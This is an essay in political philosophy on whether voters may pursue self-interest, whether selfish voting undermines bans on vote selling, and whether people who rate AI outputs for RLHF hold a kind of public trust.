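It would be unfair to ask a disadvantaged group to set its claims aside while everyone else pursued theirs. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 voters use wheelchairs. They want ramps at the public library, and the ramps would cost every voter 5 dollars. If the common good consists only of interests that all citizens share, the ramps may not be part of it, and a strict duty to vote for the common good would require the wheelchair users to give them up. The other voters could still oppose the ramps in the name of low taxes for all.

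*On the Moral Duties of Voters* raises a similar worry about appeals to the common good, since politicians often present a policy as good for everyone when it will help some people and hurt others. It argues that voters should look at who would gain and lose, and ask whether the result would be just. On this view, the wheelchair users may vote for the ramps because they could justify the ramps to anyone. The article also holds that a voter may oppose a policy that would require too great a sacrifice from her, as long as she doesn't give her own interests excessive weight.

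Turner, in *What justifies electoral voice?*, finds a place for both kinds of reason in Mill. Mill thought everyone should have a vote but wanted educated people to have more than one, which is hard to explain if votes have a single purpose. Turner answers that votes serve both to make a person's interests and point of view known, so that the legislature can take account of them, and to promote an opinion about what would be good for everyone. Even an uneducated labourer can do the first as well as anyone, so he needs a vote, but Mill thought educated people would do the second better. Few people today would accept Mill's extra votes, but a voter can reasonably think that her vote serves both purposes.

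Some voters care less about their own finances than about a group they belong to. Lovett argues in *Voter Motivation* that whether this is acceptable depends on the group's position in society. White voters who want to keep white people above others are acting against equality, while black voters who supported Barack Obama to raise the standing of black people could be acting for it. Lovett concludes that, given how badly American democracy works, voters' main obligation is to avoid voting on the basis of a privileged group identity. This is much less than Brennan or Mill would require, but it would still rule out some common ways of voting.

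The most plausible middle position is that people may pursue their own interests within the limits of justice. They may count their own interests, perhaps slightly more than other people's, but they may not support something they couldn't justify to those who would lose by it. The wheelchair users, the student and the bus passenger meet this standard, but the homeowner doesn't unless she has a better reason for abolishing the route than her 100 dollars.

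This position is compatible with a trust in which every voter is also a beneficiary. It differs somewhat from Mill's view, because his comparison of voters with jurors gives a voter's personal wishes no weight. A defender of the trust argument must either allow those wishes some weight or accuse many decent people of betraying the public. The defender can allow them some weight and still deny that a voter may use her vote for any purpose she likes.

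### When interest and conscience mix

If voters are allowed to consider both their own interests and the common good, an election may not reveal much about either. Jonathan Wolff described this problem in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). Suppose 100 people vote on a plan to build a stadium. Fifty vote by interest, and 40 of them would gain from the stadium. The other 50 vote by conscience. None of them would gain, but 20 think the stadium would be good for the town. The plan passes with 60 votes, although only 40 of the 100 voters would gain from it and only 20 of the 50 who voted by conscience think it would be good for the town.

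| Voters | Would gain from X | Think X serves the common good | Vote for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who vote by interest | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 who vote by conscience | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The stadium wins by 60 votes to 40, although only 40 people would gain from it and only 40 think it would be good for the town. The winners could truthfully say that most voters chose the stadium, but not that most people would benefit from it or thought it would be good for the town.

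In Wolff's own version, which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises, option A is in the interest of 40 percent of voters, and 20 percent, spread evenly through the electorate, believe it serves the common good. Everyone who would gain from A votes by interest, and everyone else votes by conscience. A gets 40 percent of the vote from those who would gain and 12 percent from the others (a fifth of the remaining 60 percent), for a total of 52 percent.

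Berndt Rasmussen replies that mixed motives have nothing to do with the problem. Wolff defines the common good as what is in the interest of the majority, so anyone who thinks A serves it is mistaken. Without such mistakes, A would get 40 percent and lose. She adds that a similar mistake could produce the same result among purely selfish voters. If a fifth of the people who would do better under B wrongly thought A was better for them, A would again get 52 percent.

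She is right that the problem arises only when voters are mistaken, but wrong to say that mixed motives play no part. Suppose the voters in the stadium example keep all their beliefs, including the mistaken ones. The stadium loses by 60 votes to 40 if they all vote by interest, and by the same margin if they all vote by conscience. It wins only when half vote by interest and half by conscience. In Wolff's version, A would get 40 percent of the vote if everyone voted by interest and 20 percent if everyone voted by conscience. So a mistake that wouldn't change the result if everyone voted from the same motive can decide it when motives are mixed. People will often be mistaken about the common good, since they disagree about what it is.

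This gives voters a reason to answer the same question, but not a reason to choose one question over another. *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* interprets votes as statements about the common interest, but leaves open whether people ought to vote that way. The better reason for choosing the common good is the one from the Stockholm and pub cases, that voters who answer only for themselves leave out people without a vote and give too little weight to people with a great deal at stake.

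Wolff's example also shows why conscientious voters may feel like fools. All 50 people who voted by conscience would have been better off without the stadium. It passed because 20 of them put their own interests aside while the other half of the town didn't. A duty to the common good is much easier to defend when most people follow it. When they don't, a poor voter who gives her own claims some extra weight may only be keeping others from taking advantage of her.

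### What moves voters

In 1981 Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet used American election surveys to compare two kinds of voter. "Pocketbook" voters support the government when their own finances are improving, and "sociotropic" voters support it when they think the national economy is doing well. They found that judgments about the national economy influenced votes much more than people's own finances did.

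Lovett concludes that researchers know "frustratingly little" about how far self-interest moves voters. In a review of Brennan's book on Econlib, an economics website, Bryan Caplan reports Brennan's view that voters usually focus on the common good, although many still fail to vote well. Lovett criticises Brennan and others for treating sociotropic voting, or voting based on how the national economy is doing, as altruistic. A carpenter who still has plenty of work may vote against the government in a recession because he expects to be the next to lose his job. Kinder and Kiewiet also warned that the distinction between voting on one's own finances and voting on the national economy "is not equivalent" to the one between self-interest and altruism.

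The psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban think self-interest moves voters a good deal. In *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014), they argue from survey data that researchers have missed its influence by defining it too narrowly. Besides money, people have an interest in how others treat their religion, their family life and their chances of getting a good job. Their opinions on particular issues often fit these interests, even when they appeal to principle to explain them. This is a useful correction, but a wide definition makes selfishness easier to find. A gay man who votes for laws against discrimination serves his own interest, but he is also voting for something he could justify to anyone.

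These motives are hard to separate in surveys because people don't get their interests at random. A rich man who opposes high taxes may be protecting his money, or he may have grown up among people who sincerely thought such taxes unfair. DeScioli, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Selfish and Cooperative Voting*, avoided this problem in three experiments by randomly assigning people to two groups. The participants then voted on policies with real payoffs that differed between the groups. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups' votes is good evidence that the payoffs caused it. But newly created groups have no history of unfair treatment, so their members lack the best excuse that real voters have for putting their own group first.

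People can also favour a group when doing so serves neither themselves nor the public. Lovett describes an experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel in which people learned only that they belonged to a group that preferred the painter Klee or one that preferred Kandinsky. They then divided money among the other participants. They tended to choose divisions that put their own group ahead of the other, even when a different division would have given their own group more. Lovett thinks many people vote for their party in a similar way. If so, a large part of voting is neither selfish nor public-spirited.

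This evidence can show how hard it would be for voters to meet a duty to the public, but not whether they have one. People would still owe their taxes even if most of them cheated. If voters thought only of their own wallets, they would have to change a great deal to consider others, and Mill's demand that they consider only the public good might be hopeless. If many voters already believe that they vote for the good of the country, the harder part of the duty is finding out whether they are right. The homeowner may have told herself that the bus route was a waste of public money, for example, but she could check how many people rode it.

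## Whether lawful selfish voting undermines the ban on selling votes

A homeowner who votes to abolish a bus route because it will save her 100 dollars breaks no law. If a property developer gave her 100 dollars to cast the same vote, both would be committing a crime. Yet she would gain the same amount either way, and the same neighbours would lose their bus.

Freiman thinks a state that allows self-interested voting has no good reason to forbid vote selling (the parity rejoinder). In response, people who hold the trust view but accept that voters may give their own interests some weight have to explain why a voter may profit by voting for a tax cut but not by selling her vote.

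### Freiman's case for legal sales

Freiman's case relies heavily on what he calls the presumption of voter liberty. Citizens may legally use their votes very badly, such as by voting for whoever will make them richest or for openly racist candidates. He infers that people should be free to use their votes as they like unless someone can justify stopping them. The philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone authority over them: "You might be right, but what makes you boss?" Freiman imagines a vote seller putting this question to someone who wants to stop her. Her critic may be right that the sale will lead to worse government. But he could be equally right about an unpaid vote for the same candidate, and he can't stop that.

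Estlund's question comes from the principle that nobody may coerce others without a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Freiman thinks a seller could reasonably reject interference with her sale. But the principle seems to help the losers of a bought election at least as much. The state will force them to obey the result, and they could reasonably reject a law that passed only because someone paid for the deciding vote.

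In any case, the presumption settles only who has to give reasons. The usual reason for a ban is that people should use their votes for the common good, and Freiman thinks this would justify far too much. If the state may forbid any use of a vote that neglects the common good, it may prosecute a farmer who votes for a candidate because of promised farm subsidies. It might also require everyone to pass an exam in economics and history before voting, since an ignorant voter has no good grounds to believe that her vote will help the public. Few people would accept either policy.

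Freiman then compares vote selling with two things politicians do openly. One is logrolling, in which a legislator supports a colleague's bill in return for the colleague's support for hers. Its legal status is unclear, but prosecutions are rare. Freiman says the only difference between logrolling and vote selling is that logrolling is barter, since money is just a convenient way to trade one thing for another.

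Lippert-Rasmussen gives a good answer to this in another camping example. Sociable hates collecting firewood alone and hardly cares what the group eats. Gourmet cares a great deal about dinner and hardly minds who collects the wood. They swap votes, which seems fine, as it would if each camper had an equal sum of money that she could spend only on influencing the group's decisions. So using money isn't what makes a vote sale objectionable. In both cases, people give up influence over one joint decision to gain influence over another. But a voter who sells for cash can spend the proceeds on lunch. Likewise, a legislator who trades her vote on a bridge for a colleague's vote on a hospital gets something for her constituents, while one who trades it for a car takes a bribe.

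Freiman also compares vote selling to earmarking, in which politicians direct public money to particular projects or groups, often to win their support. He argues that if it is impermissible to offer voters material incentives that appeal to their economic self-interest, then earmarking is impermissible too. Since earmarking is permissible, he concludes, so is offering such incentives. The argument is valid, but it defeats only one possible reason for a ban. Some other reason might apply to cash and not to earmarks.

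A critic of vote selling might say that the state leaves the farmer alone only because prosecuting him would mean prying into his motives. Freiman responds by imagining a policy he calls republican screening, after the political tradition that stresses civic duty. Under this policy, the state ignores votes for candidates and measures that fail some test of the common good, and it publishes the approved list in advance so that nobody wastes a vote by mistake. It doesn't question or fine the farmer. Freiman expects most supporters of democracy to dislike the policy anyway. If they do, he says, they must reject the principle that the state may disallow votes that neglect the common good, so they can't use that principle against vote selling.

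Freiman makes an exception for catastrophes. If a candidate who favoured slavery or genocide were close to winning, the state could refuse to let people vote for that candidate. But he sees no good evidence that vote markets would produce worse governments than the ones people already elect, let alone catastrophic ones.

### The parity rejoinder step by step

Put as an argument about what the law should allow, the rejoinder runs as follows.

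1. The law should let people vote for their own interest.
2. If the law should let people vote for their own interest, it should let them sell their votes, unless some difference between the two justifies treating them differently.
3. No difference between them justifies this.
4. So the law should let people sell their votes.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Step 1 is hard to deny, even for someone like Brennan who thinks narrowly selfish voting is wrong, because hardly anyone wants the state to investigate why people voted as they did. Step 2 requires only that the law be consistent. Step 3 is the weakest premise. Freiman can defend it only by rebutting each difference people have proposed between selfish voting and vote selling, and a single good one would refute it.

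The same words can also express a moral argument, in which "should let" becomes "it is morally acceptable for," though Freiman argues only for legalisation. The moral version is weaker because, if the homeowner acts badly when she votes away the bus route, showing that selling a vote is no worse does not make the sale acceptable.

### Why Carl's loss can't justify a ban

One proposed difference is that a vote sale harms people who took no part in it. Mankiw (2007) gave this answer in *On Selling Votes* after Sandel asked him whether an economist who favours voluntary exchange would let people sell their votes. In his example, Andy buys Ben's vote for 4 dollars and Carl ends up 3 dollars worse off. Mankiw didn't claim that vote sales always waste money. If Andy valued the project at 10 dollars instead of 8, the sale would get a project built that was worth more than the 9 dollars it cost.

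Sandel turned the project into a tax for the local schools to show that persuasion would cost Carl just as much. Andy, who has two children in the schools, persuades Ben that good schools will help the town's economy or raise the value of his house. Ben now values the project at 4 dollars and votes for it.

Mankiw could answer that persuasion changed what the project was worth. Andy and Ben together now value it at 12 dollars, so the three of them are better off overall, whereas the sale left them worse off. But he could not give this answer to Freiman's next example, in which Andy and Ben each happen to value the project at 4 dollars and do not talk to each other.

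| How the project passes | Andy | Ben | Carl | Total | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy values it at 8 dollars and buys Ben's vote for 4 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Andy values it at 8 dollars and persuades Ben that it is worth 4 | +5 | +1 | −3 | +3 | Yes |
| Andy and Ben each already value it at 4 dollars | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | Yes |

The sale and the ordinary selfish vote leave everyone with the same gains and losses. If Carl's 3-dollar loss justified banning the sale, it would also justify forbidding Ben to vote for a project he likes. Bet On It's *Voting, Vote-Selling, and Externalities*, a blog post replying to Mankiw, attributes the harm to voting itself. It adds that the economist Frédéric Bastiat used this point to argue for restricting the vote to well-informed people. Anyone who wants to ban vote selling because it costs bystanders money therefore has to explain why they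 wouldn't also restrict who can vote.

Perhaps a few vote sales do little damage but many would do a lot. Freiman replies that the same is true of uninformed votes, which hardly anyone wants to ban.

He also thinks a market would let people who care strongly outbid people who barely care. Suppose 50.01 percent of voters very slightly prefer one candidate, and the rest dread her so much that they would emigrate if she won. If votes were for sale, the large minority could buy enough of them to stop her. Mankiw's example works similarly if Carl is allowed to bid. The project is worth 8 dollars to Andy and his tax is 3, so he would pay Ben at most 5, which would leave Ben 2 dollars better off after paying his own tax. Carl could beat this by offering Ben a little over 2 dollars to vote no, because a no vote also saves Ben the tax. Stopping the project is worth 3 dollars to Carl, so he would pay,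 and the wasteful project would fail.

But Carl would have paid his neighbour 2 dollars to do what Ben was going to do anyway. The market would avoid the waste and still leave Carl with a reasonable complaint. So his complaint has to be about Ben offering his decision for sale, not just about the wrong project passing.

### Policing a payment and policing a motive

A more promising difference is that a motive is harder to prove than a payment. Prosecutors can find out whether 50 dollars changed hands, but they can't easily tell whether a farmer voted for subsidies to benefit himself or because he thought they would help the country.

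Lippert-Rasmussen uses this reply to defend a ban. He accepts that selling a vote may be no more wrong than casting it to win a friend's approval, but a ban on sales is easier to enforce and less intrusive than a ban on voting for approval. He also thinks that a vote market would probably change election results in ways that hurt particular groups, while votes cast to please friends probably wouldn't. In a footnote, he adds that he would accept a small fine for voting for approval if the state could enforce the rule fairly and at no cost. He compares the voter to an official who chooses among bids for public building work, and who may not choose for just any reason.

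Freiman's own answer to this reply is republican screening, which requires no inspection of motives. But screening isn't a good comparison to a ban on sales, because it lets officials decide which candidates people may elect, and a government could use the list to get rid of its rivals. A ban on sales leaves every candidate on the ballot, and the farmer may vote for any of them. Freiman anticipates part of this objection, saying that both policies stop some people from using their votes as they prefer and apply to everyone equally. That is true, but only screening takes the choice of government away from the voters.

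A better test is to imagine a machine that could detect, painlessly and without error, why each person had voted, and would discard every selfish vote. Lippert-Rasmussen's remark about the fine suggests that he might not object to something like it, but many people would. These people can't be tolerating selfish votes only because motives are hard to prove, so they need another explanation of why the law may ban sales.

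### A right to vote badly and a right to be paid for it

People sometimes have a right to do something wrong but no right to take money for it. No court will punish a member of Congress for voting against a good bill to spite its author, but she may not take $5,000 for that vote. People can also be free to give something away but not to sell it, as with kidneys in the United States.

Freiman doesn't discuss this reply directly. Given his presumption of liberty, he would probably say that someone still has to explain why the money matters. For kidneys, the explanation might be that poor people would sell out of desperation. For votes in Congress, it might be that members work for their constituents and are paid by them, which isn't true of voters. This answer seems fair, up to a point. The examples show that a right to vote badly doesn't automatically include a right to sell, but they don't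 explain why the right to sell should be withheld.

They do weaken the presumption, though. Jeffers reports a related objection by James Stacey Taylor, who argues that a market in votes can't exist unless institutions support it, so people who want one have to justify it too. This fits the market Freiman describes, in which the state would cap spending on votes and refuse to count any bought above a buyer's limit. The state might also have to let sellers give up the secrecy of their ballots so that buyers could check how they voted. Anyone who wants such a market is asking the state to do more than leave buyers and sellers alone. Taylor's point applies less well to private deals like the ones in Dodge County, where the sellers only needed the state not to prosecute them.

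### When the trustee is also a beneficiary

The trust view offers a reason why money from a buyer is different. If the grandmother had left the money to the aunt and the boy together, the aunt could take a share of the income, though taking most of it would be unfair to the boy. She still couldn't keep a broker's 500 dollars.

Likewise, if the county repairs its roads, a voter gains as one of the people the trust is meant to benefit. But the 50 dollars from a vote buyer comes from outside the trust, and the rest of the public has no share in it.

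Freiman doesn't consider this reply either, but his farmer example suggests how he would answer it. A subsidy for corn growers benefits a small group at everyone else's expense, so it can be unfair even if the growers are beneficiaries of the trust. If the aunt took 20,000 dollars from the fund for herself, she would hurt the boy far more than if she accepted 500 dollars from the broker. This answer seems right. The trust view can't clear selfish voters of wrongdoing, and voting for an outrageous subsidy may well be worse than selling a vote for 50 dollars.

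But trust law has good reason to treat the two wrongs differently. When a trust lets the trustee decide who gets what, courts are generally slow to replace an honest decision with their own, but they are much stricter about payments from outsiders. The case for this distinction is even stronger in an election, because voters are there to settle questions such as how much corn growers should get. An official who threw out the farmer's vote as too selfish would be settling that question for them. Establishing that a buyer paid the farmer, however, doesn't require a view on farm policy.

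This explains why people might object to republican screening, and even to the perfect machine, and still support a ban on vote sales. It answers step 3 of the parity rejoinder, but only for someone who already accepts that a vote is something like a trust. Freiman could deny that. He could also say that the rule against outside profits may be mainly a precaution. But the law bans many things as a precaution, and a ban on vote sales burdens honest voters very little.

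Trust law lets a trustee keep an outside profit if all the beneficiaries knowingly agree, so a whole people might likewise be able to agree to let each other sell their votes. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this objection powerful, though he thinks there might still be something wrong with the trade. He then asks how they would have reached the agreement. If votes were already for sale when they decided, some of them could reasonably refuse to be bound by the result. Otherwise, the new market would get its authority from a vote that nobody could buy.

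### Brown's promise to cut his salary

A dispute in Kentucky required judges to decide when a campaign promise becomes a bribe. In 1979 Carl Brown ran for Jefferson County commissioner against the incumbent, Earl Hartlage. At a televised press conference in August, Brown and a running mate complained that part-time commissioners were paying themselves $20,000 a year. They promised to lower the salary by $3,000, which they said would save taxpayers $36,000 over their first term.

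They soon learned that this might be a crime. Kentucky's Corrupt Practices Act forbade candidates to promise money or anything else of value in return for votes. In *Sparks v. Boggs* (1960), a Kentucky court had applied the act to candidates who offered to serve for 1 dollar a year and give the savings to charity. It reasoned that a lower salary means lower taxes, so a candidate who offers to take less pay is offering every voter money. Brown and his running mate withdrew their promise four days after making it. Brown won by 10,151 votes, and Hartlage sued to have the election declared void. The trial judge found that Brown had broken the law but let the result stand because he thought the voters had chosen fairly. The state appeals court said the judge should have ordered a new election.

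The promised savings, if shared equally among the 177,501 people who voted for either man, would have come to about 20 cents each. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the state court's judgment because it held that the First Amendment protected Brown's promise, not because the amount was small.

Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, accepted that a state may ban buying votes and even inviting people to sell them. He denied that voters must ignore their own interests: "We have never insisted that the franchise be exercised without taint of individual benefit." In his view, the hope of personal benefit is a respectable reason to vote for someone if the benefit would come through the normal processes of government and not through "some private arrangement."

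Brennan gave several reasons for treating Brown's promise as lawful. Brown made it in public, where his opponent could attack it and voters could judge it. He wasn't offering his own money. Other officials would have had to approve the lower salary as part of their public duties. All taxpayers would have benefited, including those who voted for Hartlage. And the promise depended on Brown's winning a majority, not on how any particular person voted.

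The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that candidates may promise to benefit a voter as a "taxpayer, citizen, or member of the general public." The justices weren't discussing trusts, but they drew almost the same distinction as the one between a beneficiary's share and an outside payment.

The case was decided on free speech grounds, so it settles what a state may punish a candidate for saying but leaves open whether voters act well when they accept such offers. It was also an easy case, because nearly everyone pays taxes. Brennan declined to give a general test, and said that the size of the audience and of the group that would benefit might matter in other cases. But he noted that most policies help some people more directly than others, so a promise of corn subsidies would presumably be lawful too.

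### Whether promises are different enough

Many lawful promises are much more generous than Brown's. Jacoby, in *What makes vote buying wrong*, mentions a $25,000 subsidy for first-time home buyers, a tax break for workers who earn tips, and the forgiveness of student loans. Freiman asks why a candidate may offer a voter $1,000 worth of subsidies but not $1,000 in cash.

People commonly reply that a campaign promise is public, open to everyone and impossible to enforce. Freiman answers most of this directly, using arguments he takes from Sandel. Promises often aren't open to everyone, since a corn subsidy goes to people who grow corn. Public funding makes the subsidy worse than a private payment, because taxpayers cover the cost. And voters can allow for the risk that a candidate will break her word. If corn farmers think they have a 30 percent chance of getting a promised 1,000 dollars,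 they can treat the promise as worth 300 dollars. Freiman says less about publicity. He would probably answer that vote buyers work in secret only because their trade is illegal, and that in a legal market they could advertise.

The calculation about the corn farmers leaves out the fact that if the candidate wins, a farmer gets his subsidy no matter how he voted. Suppose there are 10,000 other voters, each equally likely to vote for or against her, so that his vote has about a 0.8 percent chance of deciding the election. If the promise is worth 300 dollars to him once she is in office, his own vote for her is worth only about 2.40 dollars to him. A buyer who pays 300 dollars for his vote gives him that amount whoever wins.

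So a promise is a very weak bribe. It gives the farmer a selfish reason to want one candidate to win, but hardly any to vote for her against his own opinion. This fits Lippert-Rasmussen's distinction between ranking the possible results of an election and ranking one's own possible actions on polling day. A candidate who promises subsidies changes what people will get if they elect her, and a farmer who votes for the subsidies is still saying which candidate he wants to win, even if his reason is selfish. A buyer's cash changes only what the farmer gets for marking his ballot a certain way.

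Freiman might say that candidates keep making such promises because they work, and that a promise moving 5,000 votes can do as much damage as 5,000 bribes. It could do more, but the example of Andy, Ben and Carl has already shown that the size of the damage can't be what separates lawful votes from unlawful ones.

Being public and open to all isn't enough to make a promise acceptable either. Imagine a millionaire who announces that if she wins, she will pay every resident 50 dollars from her own fortune, however they voted. Her promise is as hard to enforce as any other, but most people would still think she was trying to buy the office. The Kentucky judges worried about this in *Sparks*, fearing that voters would end up auctioning public offices to the rich. Brennan's test handles the case better, because the millionaire's payments wouldn't come through the normal processes of government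 and wouldn't show how she would govern.

### Sandel's reply that narrow promises are wrong too

In the *New Republic*, Sandel (1996) accepted that promises aimed at narrow interests are no better than bribes, and concluded that both are wrong. He remarked that if people could sell their votes openly, the 800 million dollars then spent on bumper stickers, lawn signs and attack ads could go straight to the public. He argued that attempts to distinguish promises from bribes fail because they assume that democracy's purpose is to add up people's preferences. If that is its purpose, he wrote, there is no good reason to ban vote selling.

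This last claim is too strong. Even if an election only adds up what people want, a sold vote makes the total wrong. Ben's vote is counted as support for a project he thinks is worth nothing.

Freiman answers Sandel by reversing the argument. He grants that narrow promises may be wrong but denies that they should be crimes. Programmes for students, homeowners or the elderly don't seem objectionable just because they help one group. Freiman concludes that if candidates may lawfully appeal to voters' narrow interests with promises, they should be free to do so with cash. He is right that Sandel's comparison could be used in either direction. Which way to take it depends on whether cash and promises are alike, and the farmer's 2.40 dollars suggests that they aren't.

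Freiman adds that if a country got rid of all narrow favours, vote selling would be harmless, since buyers would have nothing to gain. That is hard to believe, because an office brings a salary, status and power even in a county that hands out no favours, and the two candidates in Dodge County wanted to be commissioner.

### Whether the line is principled or only practical

Lippert-Rasmussen himself once had more doubts about the line. In *Vote Buying and Election Promises* (2011), according to a later critic, he said the "essential distinction" is that a promise binds only the candidate, while a sale is a contract that also binds the voter. But he found it hard to see a substantial difference between the two, and Archer and colleagues quote his conclusion that vote buying is "not undemocratic per se." He later objected that a seller's vote may not express her view of the question before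 the group, which makes the line look more principled than he had allowed.

In *Vote buying and tax cut promises*, the legal scholar Brooks (2016) argues that the line between buying votes and promising tax cuts is a practical one. He compares Adam, who offers voters cash, with Eve, who promises them tax cuts. He says both are trying to manipulate voters with money, and both may wrong the public, but the state can enforce a ban only on Adam's offer. Adam pays identifiable supporters, usually before the election, and leaves evidence. Eve makes her promise to everyone, and no court could tell which voters wanted the tax cut for themselves and which thought it would help the economy. Banning her promise would also keep voters from learning what she planned to do.

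Brooks is right that some familiar contrasts between bribes and campaign promises are accidental. A bribe, like a promise, can depend on the election result. Some vote buyers give voters half a banknote before the election and the other half only if their candidate wins, and others give each voter one shoe before the election and the other afterwards. A buyer could also pay with lottery tickets, which make the reward as uncertain as any campaign promise. Brooks notes that the tickets would still go only to supporters, and thinks this may be why people regard them as bribes.

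Brooks is less convincing when he dismisses the difference in what the voter owes. If one person agrees to pick up another tomorrow, he says, it hardly matters whether they have made a contract or a promise. But the obligation in that example is the driver's, and what matters in an election is whether the voter has one. The farmer who hears about the subsidy may vote for whomever he likes without breaking his word. A voter who has taken Adam's cash has agreed to vote for Adam, even if he learns the next day that Adam is a thief. Brooks also argues that a bribe gives a voter no more incentive than a promise, because under the secret ballot he could collect either reward and vote for someone else. But to do that he would have to cheat Adam, and he couldn't cheat a buyer who took the ballot and cast it himself.

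Brooks doesn't keep strictly to his own conclusion. At one point he writes that tax-cut promises are "not as wrongful" as cash paid in advance to supporters only, which implies that Adam and Eve differ in more than enforcement. He uses "manipulation" so broadly that it is hard to see what else might separate them. If Eve means to cut taxes and tells the voters, she gives them accurate information about what they are choosing, though some will use it selfishly. Voters learn nothing from Adam's cash about what he would do in office.

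## Whether people who rate AI outputs hold a trust

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses a medical example to show how much AI companies leave raters to decide. Raters are the people whose judgments of AI outputs help to train or rank AI systems. In the example, a woman tells a chatbot that she feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One possible answer is that she should see a doctor now, because she may have depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour. Another is that she is surely healthy and should relax and get more sleep. Raters who care most about referring patients to experts will prefer the first answer, while those who care most about calming patients will prefer the second. Either choice can affect what the chatbot later tells many other people.

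Rating AI outputs somewhat resembles voting, since many people each contribute a small judgment and the result affects everyone. If voters hold a trust because they share power over others, perhaps raters do too.

### From ratings to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't make it helpful or polite. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train it towards outputs that raters prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps.

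1. Raters compare possible answers to the same prompt and rank them by some standard, such as how harmful they are.
2. If several raters ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule.
3. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a score for how well it meets the standard.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce answers with high scores.

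Buyl and colleagues give the usual formula for predicting choices from scores. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. Suppose ten raters compare the two medical answers and seven prefer the one that recommends a doctor. A reward model that predicted this split would score that answer about 0.85 points higher. But if the developer records only which answer the majority preferred, the data omit the other three raters' choices, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

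A rater gets most of her influence from the third step. The reward model scores answers that no rater has seen, so a preference for reassurance in a few medical cases can affect what the chatbot says about rashes and chest pain. This step also makes her influence hard to trace, because it mixes her choices with everyone else's. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, and Coyne thinks almost all of his analysis applies to them too.

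### Three roles for a rater

Coyne's main complaint is that developers rarely say what they want raters to do. He distinguishes three roles.

In the role he calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A rater should answer as the designers would, and they may overrule her whenever they think she got it wrong. In the evidence role, she gives them a reason to believe something they don't already know. A pharmacist who rates an answer about dosage gives them evidence about medicine, and a rater who finds a joke offensive gives them evidence about what offends people. In the authority role, her decision gives the designers a reason to act even if they disagree with it and she hasn't shown that it is correct.

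Coyne compares raters to a "mini-legislature" when they have authority. In the other two roles, they are more like clerks and witnesses. A developer should treat raters differently depending on their role.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers |
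| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree with each other |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who judge public opinion well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't treat disagreement as error |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't treat disagreement as error |

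Coyne finds the first two roles, extension and evidence, in two well-known papers from 2022. The example of extension comes from OpenAI, where Long Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were training their model, InstructGPT, to follow "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." They tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time, and they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Coyne's example of evidence comes from Anthropic, where Yuntao Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that raters agreed with each other 76 percent of the time at OpenAI and 63 percent at Anthropic.

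His examples of authority come from research outside those two companies. One is "jury learning," a 2022 method by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues in which the developer decides which groups of raters should determine the result, and in what proportions. Gordon's team argued that no system can please everyone, so someone has to choose whose views will count.

A developer can't combine all these roles. Raters who represent the public must be independent of the designers, so Coyne thinks it is inconsistent to give them authority and then dismiss them for disagreeing with the company. Vague instructions cause a related problem. In 2022, OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," without saying by whose standards. Some raters might have followed what they took to be company policy, some their own convictions, and others public opinion. The combined ratings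 would then be as hard to interpret as the result of Wolff's election, in which half the town voted according to their own interests and half according to conscience.

### Ratings for oneself and ratings for everyone

Mill's argument suggests four questions about a rater. Does she have power over other people? Does she have discretion, or only instructions to follow? Has anyone entrusted her with that power? And must she use it for the good of identifiable people?

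Coyne doesn't describe raters as trustees. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, draws on the law of trusts and similar relationships, but argues that the fiduciary duties fall on developers. Applying Mill's argument to raters therefore goes beyond what either claims.

| Group | Power over others | Discretion | Who entrusts it | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | A small share | Wide if the instructions are vague | The company that hires them | The company, and users indirectly |
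| Users who click approval | None, or a small share | Almost complete | Usually nobody | Unclear |
| Members of the public consulted on a model's rules | Usually only advice | Wide, within the questions asked | The developer, if it agrees to be bound | The public, if that is the stated purpose |
| AI systems that rate AI outputs | Potentially large effects | Only in the sense that the rules leave cases open | The developer selects them | Whomever the developer must serve |

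Whether feedback gives someone power over others depends partly on whose answers it changes. A user who asks a chatbot to be less cheerful with her, without changing anyone else's answers, is like a voter in Mill's club, who is only choosing her own company. A rater who helps decide how a widely used model answers questions about immigration is more like a voter in a parliamentary election.

Coyne draws a similar line for a different reason. He thinks a company may choose an excited or a neutral tone for its model because the model is its property and outsiders have no standing to object. But he thinks the company should get binding input from the public on whether the model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. That question has a correct answer, but refusing to give it affects democratic politics.

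Still, the comparison with Parliament exaggerates what most raters do. Nobody has to obey a chatbot, and a user who dislikes its politics can ignore it or try another. Mill himself thought influencing a voter was a smaller power than voting. A rater who makes a chatbot's account of immigration slightly more favourable to one party influences what people hear but gains no share in the power to command them.

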